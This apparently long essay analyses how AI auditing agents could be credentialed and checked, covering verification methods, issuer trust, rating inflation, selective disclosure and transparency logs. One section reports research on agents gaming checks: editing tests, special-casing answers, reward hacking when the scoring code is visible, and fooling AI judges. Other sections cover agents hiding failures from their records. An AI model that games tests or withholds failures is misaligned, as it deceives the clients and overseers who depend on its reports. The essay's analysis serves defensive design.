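|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
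| 50 | 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |

With 50 categories, the shop can find one that matches its job exactly and still learn very little from it. Luck would also make the agent's performance look more uneven than it is. If its true success rate is 90% at everything and the jobs are independent, it will score ten out of ten in about 17 of the 50 categories and seven or fewer in three or four others. An agent that chooses which cards to show could present the 17 perfect ones without being better at those tasks than at any other.

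### How far skill carries over

Having few credentials in a category matters less if success at one kind of work predicts success at another. Chishti and colleagues assume it does not, so their framework ignores α's 500 debugging jobs when it picks a security auditor. Recent measurements of language models suggest this assumption is too strict.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations tested on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. Zhu predicted each of these four from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, and three separate measures of ability raised this to 81%. The improvement disappeared with some prediction methods, though those fitted the data worse. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026)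 likewise found that models rank in nearly the same order in most academic subjects, though a smaller set of subjects departs from this order.

Coding may be one of the exceptions. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one general factor accounts for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks, yet the correlation between scores on a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge is only 0.04. *APTBench* (2025) concluded that general benchmarks predict agent performance poorly, because many models score about the same on them but differ widely on long tasks. This conflicts with Zhu's result less than it seems to, because the eleven benchmarks Zhu used for prediction included other agent tasks. Prediction between similar benchmarks works fairly well. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated fine-grained abilities from one mathematics benchmark and used them to predict which questions a model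 would get right on another. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

So α's debugging record should count for something, and its record in other kinds of security work for more. The shop has two reasons to be careful with this evidence. First, benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at almost everything, and in Zhu's data release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in general ability. A good record elsewhere may therefore predict less among agents built on models of the same age. Second, these studies compare models on tests, but two auditing companies may rent the same model and differ in their tools, care and honesty. None of the studies measured whether an agent that keeps one client's secrets will keep another's.

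Issuers should probably use narrow categories that sit inside broader ones. A reader who finds too few entries under "audit of payment code" can then also count those under "security audit", with less weight. Narrow categories are easy to merge later, but nobody can sort 500 entries that say only "software work" into narrower ones.

### Common fields, public tags and translation

Batzner and colleagues faced much the same problem with AI evaluation results, which they found in 31 different formats. Their shared format has few required fields, many optional ones, and a place for details that fit nowhere else. A record lists an unknown setting as missing rather than filling in a default. New versions can add fields without requiring changes to old records. Converters translate the output of three widely used evaluation programs into the format. By May 2026 the collection of records covered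 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

Requiring so little makes it easy to contribute, but it also lets vague entries through. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) requires a record to state whether a lower score is better but makes the minimum, maximum and uncertainty optional, so a 4.8 with no scale could still qualify. Credentials for hiring decisions need stricter requirements, including at least the task type, method, range, date and configuration. Issuers in a particular trade could then add their own fields, much as Raskar and colleagues would let each industry or region define its own credential formats.

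A common core also needs shared terms. *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) takes them from existing ontologies, structured vocabularies such as SNOMED CT for medicine. A credential maps what the agent can do onto part of the ontology, and a hash of that part serves as a compact label. The hash is useful only for exact matches, because two agents whose abilities differ by a single term get unrelated hashes. To see how similar the agents are, a reader must compare their full descriptions.

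Xiong and colleagues recommend that registries use a public list that gives every tag a unit, a valid range and a direction, with software that rejects values outside the range. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* has an informal version of such a list, with uptime as a percentage, response time in milliseconds and quality from 0 to 100. It also shows how sites can convert star ratings, at 20 points per star. The lowest rating, one star, then becomes 20, whereas an equally unhappy client on a site with a 0–100 scale can give 0. The marketplace's 4.8 becomes 96, but the shop still can't tell which jobs it came from.

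Readers can do the translating themselves when issuers have not agreed on anything. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* describes how one public website does this for ERC-8004 feedback. The site counts only feedback with approved tags and discards any value outside 0 to 100, which keeps most dollar amounts and long response times out of its average. But "responseTime" is an approved tag, and the rule ignores whether higher or lower values are better. If someone posts response times in milliseconds, an agent that takes 90 milliseconds gets 90 points and a faster one that takes 20 gets 20.

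## Checking the work and the issuer

With common fields and units, the shop would know exactly what each credential claims, but not whether the claim is true. If the testing laboratory reported "31 of 40 flaws found" without running a test, its signature would still pass verification. Somebody has to check the work, and the shop needs a reason to believe whoever checked it.

The main kinds of check differ widely in price and in what they can establish.

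| Check | What it establishes | Cost relative to the job | How to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of payment | Money moved between two accounts | Almost nothing | Pay yourself |
| Client report | What the client was willing to say | A few minutes | Impress the client, or be the client |
| Automated tests | The output meets conditions set in advance | Little, once the tests exist | Learn the tests or tamper with them |
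| Repetition by validators | The stated program gives this output for this input | Up to one extra run per validator | Control enough validators |
| Hardware attestation | A protected chip loaded certain code | Little extra computing | Break the chip's protection |
| Cryptographic proof | A model with certain weights gives this output | Roughly 40 to 95 times the computing | Prove the honest run of a poor model |
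| Expert review | What a competent person thinks of the work | Up to as much as the job | Bribe or mislead the expert |

### Payments and client reports

A payment record attached to a credential makes it slightly harder to pass off an invented job as real, but it doesn't show that the work was good. A client may pay for a careless audit before noticing the problems, and an operator can pay its own agent from a second account and lose only the transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues note that payment proof in ERC-8004 is an optional field in a separate file. *AgentValve* (2026) cites their finding that over 98% of feedback has neither that proof nor a link to a task.

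A payment is more informative if it depends on another check. In the public debate on De Rossi and colleagues' proposed standard, a developer suggested holding the client's money in escrow. The agent would receive it once a group of voters accepted the result, a trusted third party repeated the job, or the agent proved that it had run the job on protected hardware. The money could also go to the agent by default unless the client objected in time. The developer wrote such a contract and found a gap in the draft standard, which identified work only by a hash of the finished data. An agent could have an easier task validated and use that validation to collect the payment for a harder one. Giving each task an identifier before work starts would close the gap.

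Client reports are easy to collect, and for some claims they are the best evidence available. A client knows whether the agent delivered on time and answered questions. But an audit is what economists call a credence good, because the buyer can't judge its quality even after paying for it. A second report from the client a few months after delivery is therefore much more useful to the next client.

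### Tests and tool receipts

An automated test compares the agent's output with conditions written beforehand, such as the laboratory's 40 planted flaws. The flaws took engineers time to write but are easy to reuse. Each reuse gives operators another chance to learn the answers, so Chishti and colleagues recommend tests that include newly generated tasks.

If the candidate reports in its audit that a buyer can change a price, the shop can try the attack on a copy of its checkout and know within minutes whether the report is correct. No test can confirm the more valuable claim that no flaws remain. A confirmed flaw is therefore strong evidence that the candidate did the work, but a report of no flaws is weak evidence until somebody else has looked.

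Signed receipts can show part of how the agent worked. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software around the model runs each tool and signs a record of the input, output and time. If the model claims to have scanned a file but no receipt exists, the claim is false. Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of them with deliberately inserted errors. The method caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

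The same secret key signs and checks these receipts, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. The receipts help an operator catch its own model's mistakes, but they give the shop little protection against a dishonest operator. Publicly checkable signatures would not change that. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same objection to receipts from model providers, since a receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion.

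### Repeating the work

A validator can check a job by repeating it and comparing the results, provided that an honest repetition gives the same answer. Language models often fail this condition. Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in varying orders, which causes small rounding differences. These can change a word, and one changed word alters everything after it. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) removes the variation by fixing the type of GPU, the software versions and the random seed. Every output matched in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, but no outputs matched between two different types. The routines modified to fix the order of operations kept 95–98% of the usual speed.

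Their system checks work only when someone disputes it:

1. The operator deposits money, called a stake, which it can lose.
2. It runs the model, signs the result and publishes an encrypted copy.
3. During a set period, anyone may challenge the result.
4. A committee of validators, who have also deposited stakes, repeats the run on protected hardware and votes on whether the outputs are identical.
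5. If fewer than two-thirds say that they are, the operator loses some of its stake.

An undisputed job therefore costs hardly more than usual. Let G be what the operator gains by cheating, S what it loses if caught, and π the probability that someone checks. Cheating loses money on average when

(1 − π)G − πS < 0, or π > G/(G + S).

If using a cheaper model saves $1 per request and the penalty is $99, checking slightly more than one request in a hundred is enough to deter this. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) points out that a rule that works for one request can fail over 10,000 or a million requests if each penalty takes only part of the stake. If each penalty takes 10% of what remains of a $1,000 stake, the first costs $100 and the tenth only $39, while the gain from cheating stays the same.

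Repeating a job to check it can also cost less than the original job. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a validator already has the whole answer and can check many tokens in parallel, as in *VeriLLM* (2025). Some designs avoid repetition by having an AI judge score the answer's quality. According to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), a provider could then fool the judge with a good-looking answer from a smaller model than the client paid for.

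The committee protects the client only if honest validators hold at least two-thirds of the stake, as Alves and colleagues assume. Even an honest committee will reproduce a bad audit, because a matching result shows only that the stated model gave this answer to this request. ERC-8004 includes a registry for the results of such checks, but Xiong and colleagues saw no deployment of it on the main networks up to 13 May 2026.

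### Protected hardware and cryptographic proof

In hardware attestation, some processors can isolate a program in a trusted execution environment and sign a hash of the code they loaded. This is fast, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that users must trust the chip's maker and its implementation of the environment. Song adds that the method requires particular kinds of GPU. Operators often keep the machine in their own building, which gives them plenty of time to attack it.

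With a cryptographic proof, the client doesn't have to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights. It then runs the model on the request, records the intermediate values, and computes a proof that those values satisfy the model's equations. The client can check the proof against the fingerprint, the request and the answer without rerunning the model or seeing the weights.

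Many of the equations set a very long sum equal to a certain value. Xia and colleagues describe how the sumcheck protocol tests such a claim. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a small polynomial, which must agree with its previous answer. Each round halves the number of terms, so about 20 rounds reduce a sum of a million terms to a single value. If the prover started from a false sum, it will almost certainly fail to match that value.

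These proofs used to be impractical for large models. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier system that took nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens per second on one GPU for a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, and making one takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports a ratio of 41 to 50 for a 32-billion-parameter model, and a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because Solberg measured against a purpose-built integer version of the model and Anthropic against standard serving software.

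If the candidate's overnight audit used ten million tokens, proofs at Solberg's price would cost about $156, which a client might well pay for an important job. Context length is a bigger obstacle. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposed uses include proving that a particular model carried out a security analysis, but FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context. Solberg tested up to 16,384, which is still far too few to cover 22,000 lines of checkout code at once.

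Both systems also prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. The proof is exact for that version, which differs slightly from the model the client knows. For one model, the version in *Sable* chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

Checking only a sample takes less computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) split a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces and proved five, three of them chosen at random from 161. If one of those 161 pieces were false, the sample would include it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. Raising the chance of catching it to 95% would take 160 independent audits. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) check random paths through the network, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes.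 Their formal framework covers cases where the substituted model behaves very differently from the promised one, so a close imitation may escape detection. They recommend the method for repeated queries and for providers who face penalties, so it suits a company that answers a million requests better than an auditor that does one important job.

Even a complete proof shows only which program ran, not whether its answer was good. Basu notes that a proof will pass even when the model has correctly computed a confident falsehood. Song explicitly excludes the truth of results from outside tools. For the shop, a proof could support the "configuration" field of the credential and show that the candidate's model replied "no flaws found", but it could not show whether there were any flaws. A fingerprint also doesn't identify a product, because a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing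 name", as Lim and Yong put it. Someone trustworthy still has to state which fingerprint belongs to which model.

### Expert review

An expert can judge things the other checks can't, such as whether the candidate examined the right parts of the system and whether its advice would work. Confirming the reported flaws takes little time. Looking for missed ones means repeating much of the audit, so clients will usually pay to have only a sample of the code re-examined. Suppose the candidate missed five flaws, scattered independently through the code, and an expert carefully re-examines a tenth of it. The chance that at least one missed flaw lies in that tenth is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

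Experts also disagree with one another, and some may approve bad work for money. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers at random, getting a second opinion on important jobs, and tracking each reviewer's reliability. A human expert who relies on the same language model as the candidate may miss the same flaws, so the credential should also list the tools the reviewer used.

### Why believe the issuer?

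A reader who did not see the check has to rely on whoever signed the result. The AgentFacts design by Raskar and colleagues lets a client use approved lists, double audits and a reputation score for the issuer. Issuers belong to "trust zones", such as an industry or a region, and one zone can vouch for the issuers in another by cross-signing.

Lists are easy to apply. The payment card industry's standards council already keeps one for human auditors. It qualifies assessor companies, publishes their names and can remove them. But whoever keeps a list can shut out new competitors, and being on it means little outside the listed field, since an excellent assessor of payment systems may know nothing about medical software.

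Accreditation adds an examination of the issuer. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, for example, an accreditation body inspects a testing laboratory's methods, equipment and staff. This shows that the laboratory can do a given kind of test properly, but not that a particular result is right or that the laboratory took as much care in its routine work as it did during the inspection.

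Requiring two audits helps a lot if they are independent. Suppose each issuer wrongly passes a bad agent 10% of the time. Two independent issuers both pass it 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they use the same scanner, the figure rises to 5.5%. The risk is greater still if the agent picks the issuers. A bad agent that quietly tries ten independent issuers will get at least two passes 26% of the time.

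The shop could also check whether an issuer's earlier statements proved correct. If serious flaws surfaced within a year in 4 of the 100 systems that one laboratory called sound, and in 15 of the 100 that another called sound, the first laboratory looks more reliable. But the comparison takes a year and misses flaws that nobody discovered. It also favours issuers who assess easy systems. An issuer who knows this may turn away difficult clients, like the agents Tomašev and colleagues describe, which accept only easy tasks.

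Each of these methods relies on another party that must itself be trusted. The shop believes a credential because it trusts the laboratory, and it trusts the laboratory because of its accreditor, but then it needs a reason to trust the accreditor. In practice, people stop at a party they have decided to accept, as web browsers do with their built-in lists of certificate authorities. These lists can fail, as they did in 2011 when intruders used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates for Google and others. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists. Accreditation bodies partly solve the problem by evaluating one another, which creates a group whose members all lose if one of them is corrupt.

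An issuer can also end the chain by promising to pay for damage caused by a false credential. The shop then has more than the issuer's honesty to rely on, if the issuer is solvent and a court will enforce the promise. Sometimes the shop needs no issuer, because it can run the reported attack itself.

### Rating shopping, retaliation and inflation

Honest issuers can still produce a misleading record. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model sellers of financial assets who obtain several credit ratings and publish only the best. Every agency in the model gives an unbiased estimate. For simple assets the estimates nearly agree, so sellers gain little by shopping around. For complex assets the estimates differ more, so the published ratings are too high on average. More competition among agencies makes this worse, because sellers have more ratings to choose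 from.

Suppose the candidate would find 30 of 40 planted flaws on average, and results vary between equally honest laboratories with a standard deviation of 3. If it shows only the best of three results, the reader sees 32.5 on average. With the best of ten, the average rises to 34.6. Security audits are complex, and competent reviewers often disagree on them, so the model predicts a strong temptation to try several laboratories and show only the best result.

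Fear of retaliation distorts ratings from clients. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other publicly, and Resnick and Zeckhauser found in early research that 99.1% of buyers' ratings were positive. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 eBay transactions. When both sides left bad ratings, the seller's often came soon after the buyer's, which suggests retaliation, and dissatisfied buyers had reason to keep quiet. The researchers then compared eBay's system with alternatives in a laboratory market. Ratings became more informative and trade more efficient when neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own, and also when the system added a rating that only buyers could give. In 2007, eBay introduced one-sided ratings of sellers on four points, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

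Agents that rate each other could use the first remedy without a marketplace. Each side writes its credential, adds a long random number and publishes a hash of the two together. Once both hashes are public, both sides reveal what they wrote. Neither can change its credential after seeing the other's, and the random number stops anyone from finding a short rating by hashing guesses. A client can still stall the exchange by refusing to reveal an unfavourable rating, so the parties also need a deadline.

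Ratings can also rise because clients are kind. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online market for freelance work, where the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in about six years. Better work explains only part of this rise, since clients who wrote similar comments gave more stars in later years. Once most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating can keep someone from getting their next job, and few clients want to do that to a person who did acceptable work. Clients were more candid in private feedback, but those ratings also started to rise when the market began showing summaries of them to other clients.

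A client feels the same pressure when signing a reference that the agent will see and carry around. Clients are probably less likely to inflate specific facts than grades. A client might turn four stars into five out of kindness but hesitate to write that the agent found eleven flaws when it found seven.

### Paying reviewers to agree

If nobody can check a reviewer's verdict directly, the shop can compare it with another reviewer's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback: The Peer-Prediction Method* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes encouraging honesty by rewarding each reviewer according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's report on the same work.

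Suppose half of all audits are thorough and half careless, and a reviewer who studies one reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. After finding an audit thorough, the reviewer should expect another honest reviewer to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After finding it careless, the reviewer should expect the other to call it thorough with probability 0.32. The shop pays

$100 × (1 − (x − p)²),

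where x is 1 if the other reviewer says "thorough" and 0 otherwise, and p is 0.68 or 0.32, depending on what this reviewer reports. If the other reviewer is honest, an honest report earns $78 on average and a false one $65. The shop never has to know whether the audit was good.

Two reviewers who agree to call every audit "thorough" earn $90 each without reading anything. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested a peer-prediction scheme online, and participants learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. Most participants who received a fixed payment told the truth.

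*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed a correction for reviewers who assess many jobs. It scores them by how often they agree on the same job, minus how often their reviews of different jobs agree. In the example, honest reviewers agree 68% of the time on the same job and 50% on different ones, for a score of 0.18. Reviewers who always say "thorough" score 1 − 1 = 0. But reviewers could also arrange to approve every report that is longer than average and reject the rest. If half the reports are longer than average, these reviewers always agree on the same job and agree half the time on different ones, so they score 0.5 by checking only length.

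Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is unavoidable when reviewers can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to obtain. They found it better to pay reviewers for agreeing with a trusted expert on the few jobs the expert checks, and to pay them a fixed amount for the rest. Coordination is even easier for AI reviewers, because two that run on the same model may favour the same superficial features without communicating, and peer prediction would reward them for it.

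### Agents that learn to pass the check

An agent that earns money or status by passing a check has a reason to get better at passing it, which may not be the same as doing what the client wants. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by changing the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. In one version, based on real software repairs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the expected answers, and redefined what it meant for two values to be equal. A credential based on those tests would have recorded each of these passes as a success.

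Agents seem to cheat more when they can see how they are scored. The evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or 30%, on a set of AI research tasks where it could see the scoring code. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 0.7% of runs. METR thought the visible scoring code explained at least part of the difference.

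AI judges can be even easier to fool. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Zheng, Pang and colleagues wrote a program that gave every question the same irrelevant reply, with text designed to confuse the judge. It had a win rate of 86.5% on a popular test in which an AI model compares answers.

The models in these experiments are a year or more old, and newer ones will cheat at different rates. The results still give the shop good reason to prefer 27 flaws found in a new, secret test to 35 found in a published one. The laboratory should record whether the candidate could see the tests or the scoring rule, and keep both out of its reach where possible. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating almost disappeared. But hiding tests also hurts honest agents, which use them to find their own mistakes. A laboratory might therefore show agents some tests and hide the ones it scores.

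## Finding what the record leaves out

Suppose a second auditing agent applies for the shop's job. It has completed 100 audits, 70 well and 30 badly. Every client checked the work carefully and signed an honest credential, so the agent holds 100 credentials. It shows the shop only the 70 favorable ones. The purchasing agent verifies 70 signatures, finds no expired or revoked credentials, and calculates a success rate of 100%.

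That record is misleading even though every statement in it is true. The 70 credentials prove that the agent has done good work 70 times, but they would look the same whether it had done 70 jobs or 1,000. An agent that fails half the time would also collect 70 good references after about 140 jobs. Checking each reported job more carefully would not help the shop, because the problem is the jobs it never hears about.

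### Does silence give the agent away?

Economists answer this worry by arguing that an agent gains nothing by hiding part of its record if readers treat whatever is missing as bad. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may be vague about the number, but cannot lie. If a label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box without a label is empty.

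The same reasoning applies to agents. Take five agents that have each done 100 jobs, with success rates of 95%, 85%, 70%, 50% and 20%. The shop knows these five rates but not which agent has which.

1. If all five hide their records, the shop expects the average, 64%, from each of them.
2. The agents with 95%, 85% and 70% would look better if they showed their records, so they do.
3. The shop now expects 35% from a silent agent, the average of the remaining two.
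4. The agent with 50% therefore gains by showing its record too.
5. Only the agent with 20% is still silent, and its silence identifies it.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981) proved a version of it in *Good News and Bad News*, for a salesman who can conceal any of his N pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, and the salesman conceals nothing that matters. By this argument, the agent with 70 good audits might as well show its 30 failures, since the shop would count 30 missing credentials as failures anyway.

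Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces. The salesman then shows the k best, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A shop that asks for five references should likewise expect an agent to show its five best.

The buyer must know N for all of this to work. Milgrom points out that in the model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying the case where N is random and the buyer cannot verify it, but did not do so himself. The shop is in that position, because a bundle of credentials does not show how many others the agent holds.

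### When nobody knows the total

If readers are unsure whether someone has any evidence, a person with bad evidence can keep quiet and pass for a person with none. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) summarises this result from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), which examined why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the company's future earnings.

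Suppose five newcomers join the five agents above. They have the same mix of abilities but no credentials yet, and no way to prove that they have none. The agents with 50% and 20% now do best to stay silent. The shop sees seven silent agents, and their average success rate is

(5 × 64% + 50% + 20%) / 7 ≈ 56%.

The agent with 70% still shows its record, but the one with 50% looks better if it hides its own, so unravelling stops there. The worst agent now passes for one that succeeds 56% of the time. This hurts honest newcomers, because the shop would otherwise expect 64% from them. Missing results can have other innocent explanations. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's quality test is sometimes inconclusive, which gives a seller with a bad result an excuse for not disclosing it.

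An agent with some good credentials can show only those instead of staying silent. Suppose two agents each show 70 good credentials, one from 72 jobs and the other from 100. A shop that considers both histories equally likely should expect a success rate of about 84% from each, although the true rates are 97% and 70%. The better agent could show its two failures to distinguish itself, but the worse one could show two of its 30, and the records would look alike again. Admitting a few failures therefore doesn't prove that a record is complete.

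*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies the same problem in hedge funds, which often trade privately before they accept outside investors. A manager can later leave out the earliest results. However long the record shown to investors is, the full one may be longer, so they can never rule out that results are missing.

Unravelling can also fail for simpler reasons. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that even a sender known to have evidence may withhold it if disclosure is costly. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) identifies naive readers as another obstacle. A purchasing agent that just averages the credentials it receives is a naive reader.

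*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a firm that serves one customer after another and can erase the record of any sale at little cost, for instance by bribing an unhappy reviewer. An AI agent can hide a failure without a bribe, by withholding the credential that records it. In the model, buyers see the records that survive but not how many are gone. An honest firm can then stand out only by having a long good record, so buyers distrust any firm with a short one. If firms last a long time, trust takes so long to build that a good reputation brings almost no net benefit, even when only a small share of firms would cheat.

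### Numbered receipts and published failures

The shop therefore needs a way to learn the total, or at least to notice gaps. Several designs could provide one.

| Remedy | What it needs | What the agent can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered receipts | One party that numbers every job | Jobs that it found elsewhere |
| Failures published by issuers | Clients willing to publish, and a known place to look | Failures that clients keep quiet about |
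| Append-only log | Independent parties that compare copies of the log | Anything that nobody submitted |
| Proof that no bad entry exists | A log sorted by agent, and someone to check the sorting | Anything that nobody submitted |
| An entry before work starts | Readers who ignore any job without one | Jobs that it expected to fail and kept off the log |

If one marketplace arranged all 100 audits, it could number the receipts from 1 to 100. Anyone who saw only 70 of them would notice gaps. The agent could still hide a bad run at the end by showing only receipts 1 to 85, so the marketplace also has to sign the latest number and the date. The signed total lets the shop put limits on the true success rate. If an agent shows 60 good results and 10 bad ones out of 100 jobs, the rate must be between 60% and 90%. The shop can't narrow this range without knowing how many of the other 30 clients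 were unhappy and how many never wrote anything.

Numbering receipts fails when clients hire the agent directly, because 100 separate clients would each issue receipt number 1. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, has independent witnesses number the entries on each channel an agent uses, such as its tool calls or its messages to other agents, so an omission leaves a visible gap. It has a similar limit, because it doesn't cover channels without a witness.

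Clients could also publish bad results themselves, so the agent could not withhold them. But a client with a failed audit gains little by telling strangers, would reveal that its own code may be unsafe, and may fear a lawsuit.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a record that the agent doesn't control and only its owner can read. Whenever an agent calls an outside service, the service signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner, and posts it to a public log. The agent cannot forge a receipt because it never holds the signing key, and it cannot remove one from the log. Figuera designed this for owners checking on their own agents, and anyone else, such as a shop, would need the owner's help to read the receipts. Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason yet to issue receipts, and that an agent can avoid leaving a record by using only services that don't issue them.

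### Append-only logs

A transparency log is a public list that grows but never shrinks, built so that outsiders can detect any attempt to rewrite it. For a log with eight entries, it works as follows:

1. The log's operator computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each entry.
2. It hashes these fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the four results in pairs, and then the last two. This leaves a single value, the root, which depends on all eight entries.
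3. It signs the root together with the number of entries. The signed pair is called a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. For entry 3, the operator supplies the fingerprint of entry 4 and the combined fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 and of entries 5 to 8. The reader hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three values in turn, and compares the final value with the signed root. Doubling the log adds only one value to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes.

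A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of the log. If the log grows from eight entries to twelve, the operator supplies the combined fingerprint of the new four. The reader hashes that fingerprint together with the old root and should get the new root. If somebody had changed or removed one of the first eight entries, the result would not match.

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show the shop the flattering one. Readers can catch this by comparing checkpoints, or by accepting only checkpoints that independent witnesses have also signed, as in Figuera's design. Chishti and colleagues point out that signing entries does not by itself stop a log's operator from deleting some of them. They propose storing fingerprints of the evidence on a blockchain that no single participant controls.

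Agents already have a log of this kind for their identities. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) specifies one that gives every registration, new version and revocation a unique number. Anyone can ask for an agent's full history. According to It's FOSS, the internet company GoDaddy was running the service months before the Linux Foundation became involved, and a separate tool can check entries offline. The shop could learn from such a log that the authority had revoked an agent's registration in May, but not how any audit went, because the log contains no job results. Courtney and colleagues leave behaviour to separate scoring services.

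An inclusion proof shows that an entry exists, but the shop wants to know that no bad entry exists. It could download and search the whole log, or the operator could keep a second tree sorted by agent and then by outcome. In that tree, any "4417, failed" entry would come between the last entry for agent 4416 and "4417, succeeded, job 1". If two inclusion proofs show that those entries are neighbours, the tree contains no failed entry for agent 4417. But somebody has to check regularly that the operator sorted the tree correctly and copied every entry into it.

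### What never reached the log

These proofs cover only what somebody entered. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no method can detect omissions if it relies on records that the audited party writes. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent did 70 jobs and recorded them all. In the other, it did 100 and recorded only the 70 good ones. The signatures, hashes and checkpoints are identical, so any rule based on them that correctly accepts the first record as complete will wrongly accept the second.

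In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent system's records. A hash chain over the log that the system kept about itself caught none of them, while a log kept outside the system caught all 28.

A clean record is much easier to refute than to establish. A single authentic report of a failed audit disproves the claim that all audits succeeded. To support the claim, the shop would need evidence from someone outside the agent's control who would have seen every failure. Zhao recommends naming such a second writer for every important type of action.

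For paid work, a payment company could keep the second record of each job. If it confirms that 100 clients paid an agent for audits and the agent has only 70 credentials, the agent has 30 missing credentials to explain. Accountants use the same method when they start from outside documents and look for the matching entries in a firm's books. Few records of agents' work allow this comparison today. Xiong and colleagues found that almost none of the feedback under ERC-8004 includes proof of payment or a link to a task.

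A log alone does not ensure that bad references are recorded. Major browsers reject a website certificate unless it comes with evidence that a public log has received it, so anyone who wants to use a certificate has to log it. But an agent gains nothing from having a bad reference accepted. If the shop ignores references that are missing from the log, the agent has an incentive to leave the bad ones out.

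The client and the agent can get round this by logging each job before it starts. They both sign an opening entry with the type of task and a deadline, and add the result later. The shop then ignores any success without an opening entry and asks about any opening entry without a result. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, requiring researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. The agent has to decide whether to log a job before it knows the result, but it can still leave out jobs it expects to fail.

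An agent can also split its work between names. Suppose 60 of its 100 audits were easy and it succeeded at 54, while 40 were hard and it succeeded at 16. If it had used one name for the easy audits and another for the hard ones, the first name would have a complete and accurate record of 90% success. Checking a log would reveal nothing wrong with either record, and, as Gatta and colleagues note, a registry entry does not establish who is behind a name.

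The shop can partly protect itself with a contract that requires the operator to declare that the list covers every audit of payment code since January, under all its names. The shop cannot verify that statement, but it may be able to recover damages if the statement turns out to be false.

### Revocation, correction and reply

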